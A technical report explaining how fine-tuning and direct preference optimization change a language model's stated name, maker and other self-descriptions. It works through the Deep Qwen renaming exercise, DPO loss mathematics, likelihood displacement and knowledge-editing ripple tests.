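# How far fine-tuned changes to a model's self-description spread to its other beliefs

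## What a language model says about itself and how training puts it there

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to hold a conversation, and nearly all of them can answer questions about themselves. A typical assistant answers "Who are you?" with a name and a maker. Developers train the model to give that answer, and anyone who can continue the training can replace it. Companies do this when they release their own version of another developer's model, and researchers do it to study how models store knowledge.

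An assistant can usually state more about itself than its name, such as its maker, its knowledge cutoff, how it was trained and what kinds of input it accepts. When someone changes the name, these other answers may change with it, stay the same, or contradict it.

### How a chat model is built

A language model is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network's output moves closer to some target. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and hold whatever the model retains from it. They contain no separate entries where the model could look up facts, whether about Paris or about itself.

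The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of books, web pages and computer code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, it needs some grasp of multiplication, and to continue a story about two rival colleagues, it has to keep track of what each of them wants. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text but has no settled role. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that a base model given a question may well continue with a second question, because questions often come in runs in its training text.

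Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers in dialogues between a user and an assistant. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on far less text, chosen more carefully. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Šekrst counts about 0.65 billion tokens of such dialogues, compared with four trillion tokens of pretraining text, or roughly one part in six thousand.

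Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without the second network. A pair can concern anything, including the model's name. Šekrst stresses that the people who rank the answers see only the text, not any internal state it might purport to describe.

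Marks and colleagues regard the result of training as a character, "the Assistant", whose text the network generates. Such a character, with its traits and history, is usually called a persona.

An assistant's answers also depend on its system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation that tells the model how to act and often gives its name. Changing this text does not change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation with its Claude models, but updates to these prompts do not affect the API, the interface through which other people's software calls the model. The same model can therefore describe itself differently depending on where it is used. In *Cheating with model providing?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a programmer reports that GPT-4o described itself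 as based on GPT-3.5 when called through the API, and as based on GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website. Another user attributed the difference to the website's system prompt. Tests of how fine-tuning changed a model's self-description therefore have to keep the system prompt constant or leave it out.

### Why a model has to learn its own name

A language model cannot directly observe who made it, how large it is or when it was trained. When it processes a question, it converts the tokens into numbers and passes these through its weights, but the numbers don't include its maker's name or a count of the weights. Pretraining text cannot reliably supply these facts either, because developers have to gather it before the finished model exists. That text does contain a great deal about earlier models, which helps to explain why some released models introduce themselves under another model's name.

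Developers write answers to questions about the model and train the model on them. Ai2's *olmo 2 hard coded* is a set of 24 short dialogues, repeated several times, made for this purpose. One gives the model's name, OLMo, and what it stands for. Others cover who built it, its two stages of training and the fact that it is not ChatGPT. Another trains the model to answer a question about its favourite drink by saying that language models have no such preferences but that it is partial to kombucha. The model learns this answer the same way it learns who built it, and the process doesn't involve inspecting the model.

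The Marin Community, an open development project, takes a more systematic approach. Its identity data fall into ten categories, with separate examples for who developed the model, who trained it, who maintains it and who might be hosting it. Some examples cover facts that the developers chose to leave out, so the model also learns from text what to say it doesn't know about itself. For instance, it is trained to answer a question about its release date by saying that the date is not known and that it should not guess.

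System prompts also give these facts piecemeal. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's version name near the beginning and its knowledge cutoff, the end of June 2026, near the end. A passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), covers a temporary suspension of two Anthropic models. The suspension came after the training data ended, and according to the prompt, Claude knows of it "only from this notice".

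Models do have some knowledge of their own competence. Research reviewed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models can judge fairly well whether they know an answer, possibly through dedicated circuits. But *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Neither result shows that a model can observe who made it.

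The training cutoff is a borderline case. A model could in principle estimate it from the latest events it can recall, but only roughly. Ai2 warns that a model's effective cutoff may be older than the advertised one, so that it repeats outdated facts as current. A model can therefore give the cutoff its developer intended and still be wrong about where its knowledge ends.

### Self-description, self-knowledge and self-model

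A model's self-description is what it says about itself when asked, such as its name ("I am OLMo") or its maker. Its self-knowledge is the set of claims about itself that it can state or use, including false ones it learned in training. Its self-model is this self-knowledge plus the links that make one answer follow from another.

Ai2's dialogues show why the links need their own term. In one dialogue, the model learns to say that Ai2 built it. In another, about the institute itself, it learns that Ai2 has its headquarters in Seattle. None of the dialogues covers whether the model comes from Seattle. A model with a connected self-model would combine the two facts and say yes if asked, while a model that had only memorised the set could reproduce all 24 answers and still be unable to answer this question.

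In the Marin data, the model's name is "Marin's Latest MoE". MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network is active for any given token, so the name indicates something about the architecture. Yet when a user asks whether the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, it is trained to reply that this information is not known. The developers evidently noticed the conflict, because they labelled the topic as architecture details "beyond the model's supplied name". Whether the trained model stays within that boundary depends on how its name connects with everything else it has learned about mixtures of experts.

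Such connections can form without direct training. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training had included no examples of it doing so.

### What "belief" means here

In this report, a model's "belief" means a stable pattern in what it says and does. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, counting a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does. The paper's test is fairly strict, because the model must state the fact as its own knowledge and fails if it attributes the fact to the prompt.

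Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make the idea measurable. They question a model about the same case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, in 16 different ways. Depending on the question, the model has to give a probability, make a decision, or say whether it would take a bet at given odds. They infer a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers, then check whether it predicts the rest. It does so well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. They did not study identity, but the same reasoning applies. If a model believes that Ai2 built it, this ought to show when it is asked directly, when the question is reworded, and when a user asks which organisation to send a complaint to. If only the direct answer is right, training has taught the model little more than that answer. Slocum and colleagues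 (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, add two requirements, that the belief persist when challenged and that it resemble real knowledge inside the network.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare question-answering system does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because it generates likely continuations of text and does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. A reader who agrees can replace "believes" with "answers and acts as if" throughout this report without changing any finding about identity edits.

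We can leave consciousness aside for a similar reason. Šekrst argues that a model's trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation, since training text accounts for both. We don't need to take the model's word about its maker or cutoff date, because the developer's records show whether its answer is true and its behaviour shows whether it believes that answer.

### A new name and three old questions

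Suppose a company downloads a model that introduces itself as Alder, made by a firm called Northgate. Alder handles only text, and its training data end in March 2025. The company fine-tunes it on a few hundred dialogues in which the assistant calls itself Birch. This is an identity edit, meaning fine-tuning intended to replace a model's stated identity. A user then asks Birch who made it, when its training data end and whether it can read images.

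When a company fine-tunes and renames a model that Northgate pretrained, "Northgate" is still a fair answer when the model is asked who made it, and so is an answer that names both firms. Pretraining is most of the work, and the company added only a little training, though it probably wants the answer to change. If Northgate had only renamed its own model, "Northgate" would be the only right answer. The new name does not determine which of these cases applies.

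Fine-tuning Alder on a few hundred dialogues about its name should leave its knowledge cutoff at March 2025, apart from any later information those dialogues contain. Renaming Alder also does not enable it to read images, because that requires a part of the network that it lacks.

If the company trains the model to call itself by a famous name, such as Claude, the pretraining text already links that name to Anthropic and quite possibly to reading images. A model whose beliefs about itself are tightly connected might then name Anthropic as its maker and offer to look at a photograph, giving answers that are consistent with each other but false. A model without such connections would still give the correct date and the correct answer about images, but only because the new name had not affected its old answers. An unchanged answer alone doesn't show whether the model has kept a true fact separate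 from its new name or has failed to connect the two.

Different names don't always mean different models. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model and differ in their safety measures and in who may use them. Someone who retrained one to call itself by the other's name would want very little else about it to change.

In a system prompt, a developer can choose which parts of a model's self-description to change by editing the text. A ChatGPT-style prompt that Willison (2024) recorded has one line for the name and maker, one for the knowledge cutoff and one for image input, and each can be edited without changing the others. The weights have no separate line for each fact, so training on the name also adjusts numbers that help produce the other answers. Unless the developer includes examples of those answers, the training data doesn't specify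 what should happen to them.

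## How preference training changes a model's name

*Post-training of LLMs* (2025), a short online course by Banghua Zhu on DeepLearning.AI, includes an exercise that renames a small chat model. The exercise uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights. Before training, the model introduces itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. Afterwards, it should introduce itself as Deep Qwen.

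### The Deep Qwen exercise

Zhu starts with about 1,000 conversations in which a user asks an assistant who it is. They appear to come from *Identity*, mrfakename's public dataset for developers whose models give the wrong name. Questions in an early file by mrfakename include "Who made you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?".

The exercise keeps only the questions and discards the original answers. For each question, a program uses Qwen to generate a new answer and stores it as the rejected one. It then copies that answer, replaces every "Qwen" with "Deep Qwen", and stores the copy as the chosen one. The two answers in a pair differ only in the name, and nobody has to write or rank them.

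A question about the maker affects the training only when the answer also contains the model's name. If Qwen answers "Who made you?" by mentioning only Alibaba Cloud, the program finds no name to replace, and the pair consists of two identical answers. DPO works on the difference between the answers, so such a pair has no effect on the weights.

Zhu also replaces Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and developer, with a neutral one that only describes a helpful assistant. With the default prompt left in place, the model would be trained to say "Deep Qwen" right after being called "Qwen". The name and developer in its answers have to come from its weights when the prompt is neutral. The training therefore doesn't cover the case where someone later restores the default prompt.

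In *Post-training of LLMs*, Zhu shows a finished model that calls itself Deep Qwen, and he states that everything else stays the same, including its developer and its knowledge. He asks the model what its name is, whether it is ChatGPT, and what it can say about its name and organisation. Only the last question concerns the developer, and none concerns the model's training or abilities. The DPO formula shows why his claim is plausible, but three answers are too few to establish it.

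Some learners could not reproduce the result. In the course forum thread *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*, Saurav describes a model that gave a different identity for each prompt. Another user pointed out that the notebook trains a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, on at most 100 pairs, and loads Zhu's finished Qwen model only for the demonstration. But Saurav had also trained the half-billion-weight Qwen on a GPU with 1,000 rows, and that run produced gibberish too. A third participant eventually got DPO to work on this model and attributed the success mainly to better hyperparameters (the settings that control training, such as the size of each update). The same participant found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone also worked.

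An earlier lesson in the course, *basics of dpo*, warns that if the chosen answers always contain a few special words that the rejected ones lack, training can exploit this shortcut and become fragile, and it may need much more tuning. The warning fits these failures, since "Deep" is such a word in the Deep Qwen data. Yet the lesson also recommends making identity pairs by swapping the name, because this automatically produces a lot of data.

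### The loss and what it rewards

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goal is to increase a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is, without moving the model too far from where it started. For any given reward, a formula gives the model that best strikes this balance. The paper rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. One other term remains, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so DPO doesn't need a separate scoring network.

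For one pair, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"). The probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before training. The difference $\Delta_i$, where $i$ is $w$ or $l$, measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The developer sets $\beta$, and $m$ is the margin, the amount by which training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1,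 and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The full loss is the average over all pairs.

In an invented example, the chosen answer says "Deep Qwen" and the rejected one says "Qwen". The reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −14 and the rejected one −6. Values closer to zero mean more likely answers, and the gap of 8 makes the old name about 3,000 times as likely as the new one. After training, the values are −9 and −12. The chosen answer has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 6, a difference of 11. Multiplying this by $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 1.1, for which the loss is 0.287. Before training, the model and the reference were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.693.

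Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, however unlikely the new name is, because the margin measures change since the start of training. The loss can therefore fall while the old name is still more likely than the new one. In this example, the two answers become equally likely only when the margin reaches 0.8, which corresponds to a loss of 0.371. If a run stops at 0.45, the loss has clearly fallen, but the model would still be more likely to call itself Qwen.

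The gradient, which tells training how to adjust each weight, is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the list of slopes that give how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to $\nabla_\theta L$, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.25 once the margin reaches 1.1, so pairs the model has already learned have less effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause a model to degenerate.

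The setting $\beta$ determines how much the model has to change to reach a given margin. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 1.1 requires a change of 11 in the difference between the log-probabilities, while at 0.5 a change of 2.2 is enough. A low $\beta$ therefore allows, and to some extent encourages, larger departures from the original model.

### Why the creator gets little direct pressure

Suppose the rejected answer is "I am Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" and the chosen one is "I am Deep Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The margin between the two answers is therefore the sum of contributions from the opening, the name and the ending.

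The opening, "I am", contributes nothing because it follows the same text in both answers, so the model gives it the same probability in each and the two terms cancel. This holds for any weights, so the gradient from the opening is also exactly zero.

The answers diverge at the next token, where one continues with "Deep" and the other with "Qwen". Most of the intended effect of training on the pair occurs at this token.

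The ending, "created by Alibaba Cloud", is the same in both answers but follows different text. The model might give it a probability of 0.95 after "Qwen" and 0.90 after "Deep Qwen". These two terms nearly cancel, because a weight change that makes "Alibaba Cloud" more likely after one name will usually make it more likely after the other. Even raising the probability after "Deep Qwen" from 0.90 to 1 would add only about 0.01 to the margin, compared with the total of 1.1 in the worked example.

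The remaining pressure on the ending favours Alibaba Cloud after the new name and disfavours it after the old one. The pairs never reward a different maker. Zhu says the developer stays the same, which is what one would expect from how he built the data. It doesn't show that the model has worked out that a renamed Qwen still comes from Alibaba Cloud.

Research on other tasks suggests that the cancellation can be far from perfect. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, train models on pairs made of a wrong solution and a minimally corrected version of it. They argue that if the full answers were compared, most of the gradient would come from text that was already correct. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, describe the same problem in structured records that differ in only a few tokens, and call it gradient dilution. In an identity pair, the ending may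 be many times longer than the name, so small uncancelled gradients from each token in the ending can add up.

Both groups changed the loss in response. Deshmukh and colleagues apply the DPO comparison only to tokens that the correction changed. If the wrong answer is ABCD and the corrected one is AXCZ, their loss compares X and Z with B and D, and leaves out C even though it comes after a change. Fodeh and colleagues add a term that protects correct tokens to which the model gives low probability. *TD-DPO* (2026), written for conversations about autism care, weights differing and shared tokens separately. The approach in *Projected Distillation* would remove all direct pressure on "Alibaba Cloud" if applied to the Deep Qwen pairs. None of these papers tested name changes.

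The probability of "Alibaba Cloud" can change even without direct pressure, because the same weights produce all the tokens. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) works out the effect of one small update. The update raises the margin, but it makes an individual token in the chosen answer less likely if the weight change that raises the margin conflicts with the one that would make that token more likely. A model could therefore become better at preferring "Deep Qwen" and slightly worse at naming its maker while the loss improves.

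The same sharing of weights also makes the edit useful. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how a single training step on one pair affected other answers. Answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the effect on unrelated answers was negligible. This helps explain how a model trained on "I am Deep Qwen" can also learn to say "My name is Deep Qwen". When training used many pairs, their effects on related answers interfered with each other. Whether "Alibaba Cloud made me" counts as related to "I am Deep Qwen" depends on the model's internal representations, and the loss doesn't determine it.

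### Probability that goes to a third answer

The margin depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can grow while both answers become less likely. Suppose that in the worked example the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1, from −14 to −15, and the rejected answer's by 12, from −6 to −18. The difference would again be 11 and the loss 0.287.

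| | Chosen ("Deep Qwen") | Rejected ("Qwen") | Loss | Probability of both answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −14 | −6 | 0.693 | 0.25% |
| Chosen answer rises | −9 | −12 | 0.287 | 0.013% |
| Both answers fall | −15 | −18 | 0.287 | 0.00003% |

Even when the chosen answer becomes more likely, the two answers together lose about 95 per cent of their probability, because the rejected answer started out much more likely than the chosen one. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must gain what these two lose. The edit has worked if that probability goes to other ways of saying "I am Deep Qwen" and failed if it goes to "I am ChatGPT", but the training loss is the same in both cases.

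Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt with one-token answers, to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect also appeared in a realistic task, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests using pairs in which both answers were often refusals. The model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

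The reason lies in how much the two answers have in common. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. After one small step with learning rate $\eta$ (the size of the step), the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

The term $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is the effect of pushing the chosen answer up. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much pushing the rejected answer down also lowers the chosen one, and it is large when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways. If the second effect is larger than the first, the chosen answer becomes less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this connection gradient entanglement. In one-word pairs the two gradients overlap a lot, so the bracketed expression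 can be small and can be positive or negative.

Pairs of answers that differ in one word may not always cause displacement. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement in ordinary preference data, whereas a measure based on the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted it well. Answers that differ in one word probably have very similar representations, which would put them at risk, but the experiments did not include identity pairs.

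Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, studied where DPO moves probability. One of their experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the same model as the Deep Qwen exercise. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. They also showed theoretically that probability taken from a pair can move to whichever answer was already most likely.

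*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, probability concentrates on answers that are already likely, and even the chosen answer can become less likely. In the Deep Qwen exercise, the rejected answer is the model's own, so it is fairly likely at first. As training continues, it becomes rare, and lowering its probability further does more harm than good. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the updates and the length of the run, which fits the experience of the learner who succeeded by changing the hyperparameters.

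Another weakness of the small-model version of the exercise is that its pairs contain Qwen's answers, but the model being trained is SmolLM2. DPO therefore suppresses an answer that SmolLM2 was already unlikely to give. This could have contributed to the changing identities that Saurav saw, though a model of that size may not have had a stable identity before training either.

### Pairs and examples that cover more than the name

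Dicta, a research centre in Jerusalem, used a wider set of answers for its Hebrew models. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, generated 3,000 conversations about the model's identity and included them in SFT, so that the model learned to answer "Who are you?" with "I am Dicta-LM". For DPO, they then reused these answers as the chosen ones and had a language model write the rejected ones, which present the assistant as ChatGPT, for example. The DPO dataset of 260,000 pairs included a few thousand on identity and on answering in the user's language.

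The effect of DPO on a model's name depends on whether the model learned that name in an earlier stage. The Deep Qwen exercise starts DPO when the new name is still very unlikely. Dicta's models have already learned their name by then, so the intended answer is probably also the most likely one. If training lowers the probability of "I am ChatGPT" and that probability moves to the most likely answer, Dicta's models should give the intended name.

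The content of the rejected answer also affects what a pair can teach. The two answers in each Deep Qwen pair differ only in the assistant's name. But a rejected answer that presents the assistant as ChatGPT may also name OpenAI as its maker. The two answers then differ in maker as well as name, so training makes both "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" less likely. This gives the model direct evidence that OpenAI did not make it and, if the chosen answer names Dicta, that Dicta did.

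It is hard to tell how much the rejected answers contributed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the outcome depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and that the rejected ones may have a fairly limited effect. Dicta's SFT examples could therefore have caused most of any change in the model's name. Shmidman and colleagues tested the finished models on tasks such as translation, summarisation and Israeli trivia, but report no test of identity.

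Unlike preference data, the Marin Community's identity data have a single correct answer for each conversation and no rejected one. The developers intend the data as a small part of a larger pretraining mixture. The set contains 896,422 conversations with about 100 million tokens. A language model, GLM-5.2, wrote the users' questions in many styles, from formal enquiries to slang, while the assistant's answers come from a short list of fixed texts. Training on the same fact with many wordings of the question should make the answer less dependent on any one wording.

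The ten categories separate facts that a name swap would group together. They include categories for the model's makers, facts left unstated, outside contributors, training data from other models, indirect questions about identity, and false claims that the assistant is another model. When a user claims that the assistant is Gemini, the answer rejects both that name and Google as the trainer.

Some answers also teach the model which conclusions not to draw. A user who hears that NVIDIA contributed to the model might conclude that NVIDIA built it. The trained answer acknowledges the contribution and adds that such contributions "do not change who trained me". It treats the use of data from DeepSeek's models the same way. These examples teach the model how two facts about itself are related, which a new name or a list of separate facts would not do.

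The answers don't always fit the questions. One user asks whether the organisation serving the model also built it, and the reply is about training data from other models. Another asks whether the model consists of specialised parts and is told only the model's name, "Marin's Latest MoE". The developers acknowledge that a small fraction of the conversations is awkward or loosely matched. With fixed answers, such mismatches could teach a model to recite a standard sentence whenever a question seems to be about its origins.

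If the company that renamed Alder to Birch swaps only the name in Alder's answers, its pairs contain nothing that would replace Northgate as the maker. To change the maker too, it needs pairs in which the chosen answer names the company as the maker and the rejected one names Northgate. A pair in which both answers give March 2025 as the knowledge cutoff does almost nothing to preserve that date. To preserve it, the company would need a rejected answer with a wrong date, or it could train on the correct answer directly, as with the Marin data.

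## Which other answers should change with the name

To judge whether a name edit spread too far or not far enough, we need to know which answers should have changed. Research on knowledge editing, which replaces single facts in a trained model, offers a starting point. Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami), and an edit replaces the object. In the Deep Qwen exercise, the subject is the model, the relation is its name, and the object changes from "Qwen" to "Deep Qwen".

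### Four tests of an edit

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the question used in training. For Deep Qwen, this means how often the model answers "Who are you?" with the new name. Paraphrase generalization is how often it gives the new answer when the question is worded differently, as in "What should I call you?". Locality, or specificity, is how often unrelated answers stay the same. For example, the model should still say that Paris is the capital of France and that OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

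A model could do well on all of these and have learned little more than a new reply to questions about its name. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests for ripple effects, the changes to other facts that should follow when one fact changes. For example, if Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a new league. Similarly, if the model's name is now Deep Qwen, it should say that its name begins with D, no longer Q.

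Many ripple tests use multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a question as a chain in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. For example, "In which country is the company that created you?" leads from the model to Alibaba Cloud, and from Alibaba Cloud to China. The question doesn't mention Alibaba Cloud, so the model has to supply that link.

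Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, express success and damage as two rates. They divide the facts around an edit into a set $C_c$ that should change and a set $C_s$ that should stay the same:

$$\text{positive ripple rate} = \frac{\text{facts in } C_c \text{ with the intended new answer}}{|C_c|}$$

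$$\text{negative ripple rate} = \frac{\text{facts in } C_s \text{ answered correctly before the edit but not after}}{|C_s|}$$

If five answers should change and four change as intended, the positive rate is 80 per cent. If ten should stay the same and two change, the negative rate is 20 per cent. Both rates depend on how the testers sort the facts. If the renamed model still says that Alibaba Cloud created it, the answer counts as a failure when the testers put the creator in $C_c$ and as a success when they put it in $C_s$.

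### Six kinds of related fact

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, sorts its tests into six categories, each of which has a counterpart for a model with a new name. Their running example gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Category | Prince's new sibling | Deep Qwen's new name |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization: what follows from the logic of the relation | Prince is also Carminowe's sibling | "Which assistant has the name Deep Qwen?" (I do) |
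| Compositionality I: the edit combined with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | "What letter does your name begin with?" (D) |
| Compositionality II: the edit reached through a different subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | "What is the name of the assistant that wrote the last reply?" (Deep Qwen) |
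| Subject aliasing: the same subject under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | "What is this chatbot's name?" (Deep Qwen) |
| Preservation: other objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | "Do you have any other names?" (it depends) |
| Relation specificity: other facts about the same subject | Prince's mother is the same | "How many weights do you have?" (about half a billion) |

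The answer to the preservation question depends on whether the new name adds to the old one or replaces it. A person can have several siblings but only one date of birth, so a new sibling joins the others, while a new date of birth replaces the old one. Models often have several names, including a family name such as Qwen and a full version name such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. If "Deep Qwen" is an additional name, the model should keep "Qwen" as well, but if it is a replacement, the model should keep "Qwen" only as a former name.

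Testing relation specificity requires deciding which relations depend on the edited one. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations and wrote the dependencies by hand, but they were not fully consistent. In their illustration, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling, but one of their rules for generating tests infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would give Prince a new one. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. For a renamed model, the hardest relation to classify is its creator, because the creator may or may not depend on the name.

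### Three readings of "I am Deep Qwen"

The sentence "I am Deep Qwen" fits at least three accounts of what happened to the model.

The fine-tuned model could be the same model with a new name, as when a company rebrands a product. Zhu interprets it this way in *DPO in practice*, the lesson that contains the exercise.

It could also be a derivative, a new product that another firm built from Alibaba Cloud's model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the half-billion-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify the model and release the result. For example, Stackpulse Cloud's *Model Card for Qybera2.5-0* describes an assistant that the firm developed by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the same model that Zhu renamed.

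Deep Qwen could also be a different model that was never Qwen. This is false of the model in the exercise, but a developer might want it for a fictional character, or to hide where a product came from. Training could also produce it unintentionally, if the model comes to treat "Deep Qwen" as the name of some other assistant. The new name at least hints at a connection to Qwen, which a name like "Birch" would not.

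The table shows coherent answers to twelve questions under each reading. "Open" means that the new name alone does not supply an answer, though a fuller story from the developer might.

| Question | Same model, renamed | Derivative by another firm | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | Deep Qwen | Deep Qwen | Deep Qwen |
| Are you Qwen? | Yes, under a new name | No, but I am built on Qwen | No |
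| Who created you? | Alibaba Cloud | The other firm, using Alibaba Cloud's model | Open |
| What is your creator's home country? | China | The other firm's country | Open |
| Which models are your siblings? | The other Qwen2.5 models | The firm's other models, with Qwen2.5 as more distant relatives | Open |
| When do your training data end? | Same date as before | Same date, unless the firm added later material | Open |
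| How large are you? | About half a billion weights | About half a billion weights | Open |
| Can you read images? | No | No | Open |
| Did you have an earlier name? | Yes, Qwen | No, but the model I come from is Qwen | No |
| Who makes Deep Qwen? | Alibaba Cloud | The other firm | Open |
| Who makes Claude? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who am I? | I don't know, unless you have told me | I don't know, unless you have told me | I don't know, unless you have told me |

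The questions about Claude and the user test whether the change stays local, so their answers are the same in every column. A model that answers "Who am I?" with "You are Deep Qwen" has linked the name to a pattern of words rather than to itself.

Some pairs of answers have to agree whichever reading is right. "Who created you?" and "Who makes Deep Qwen?" concern the same company, although the second question refers to the model as a product. A model might answer "Alibaba Cloud" to the first and "DeepSeek" to the second because of the word "Deep", which would be incoherent under all three readings. The home country a model gives for its creator also has to match the creator it names. Testers can therefore detect some incoherence without knowing what the developer intended.

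The question about sibling models matters partly because a model's answer to it can affect its answer to the question about images. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen2.5 comes in seven open sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and has been used to build specialised models for mathematics and code, as well as multimodal models, which handle more than text. A renamed model that correctly counts the multimodal models among its relatives might wrongly conclude that it can read images too.

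### Why a new belief does not settle the old ones

Philosophers use the term belief revision for the problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that anyone who edits a model's facts faces this problem, which still has no single accepted theory. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Someone who believes the report has to change their old beliefs, but the report doesn't determine whether both men are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else.

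The problem is harder when the new name already belongs to something else. Suppose someone trains Qwen to say "I am Claude". The model already believes that Alibaba Cloud made it and that Anthropic made Claude, and these beliefs conflict if it is Claude. If it keeps the belief about itself, it has to conclude that Alibaba Cloud made Claude, which damages its knowledge of the world. If it keeps the belief about Claude, it has to conclude that Anthropic made it, which is false. It can keep both only by treating "Claude" as a name that two models share.

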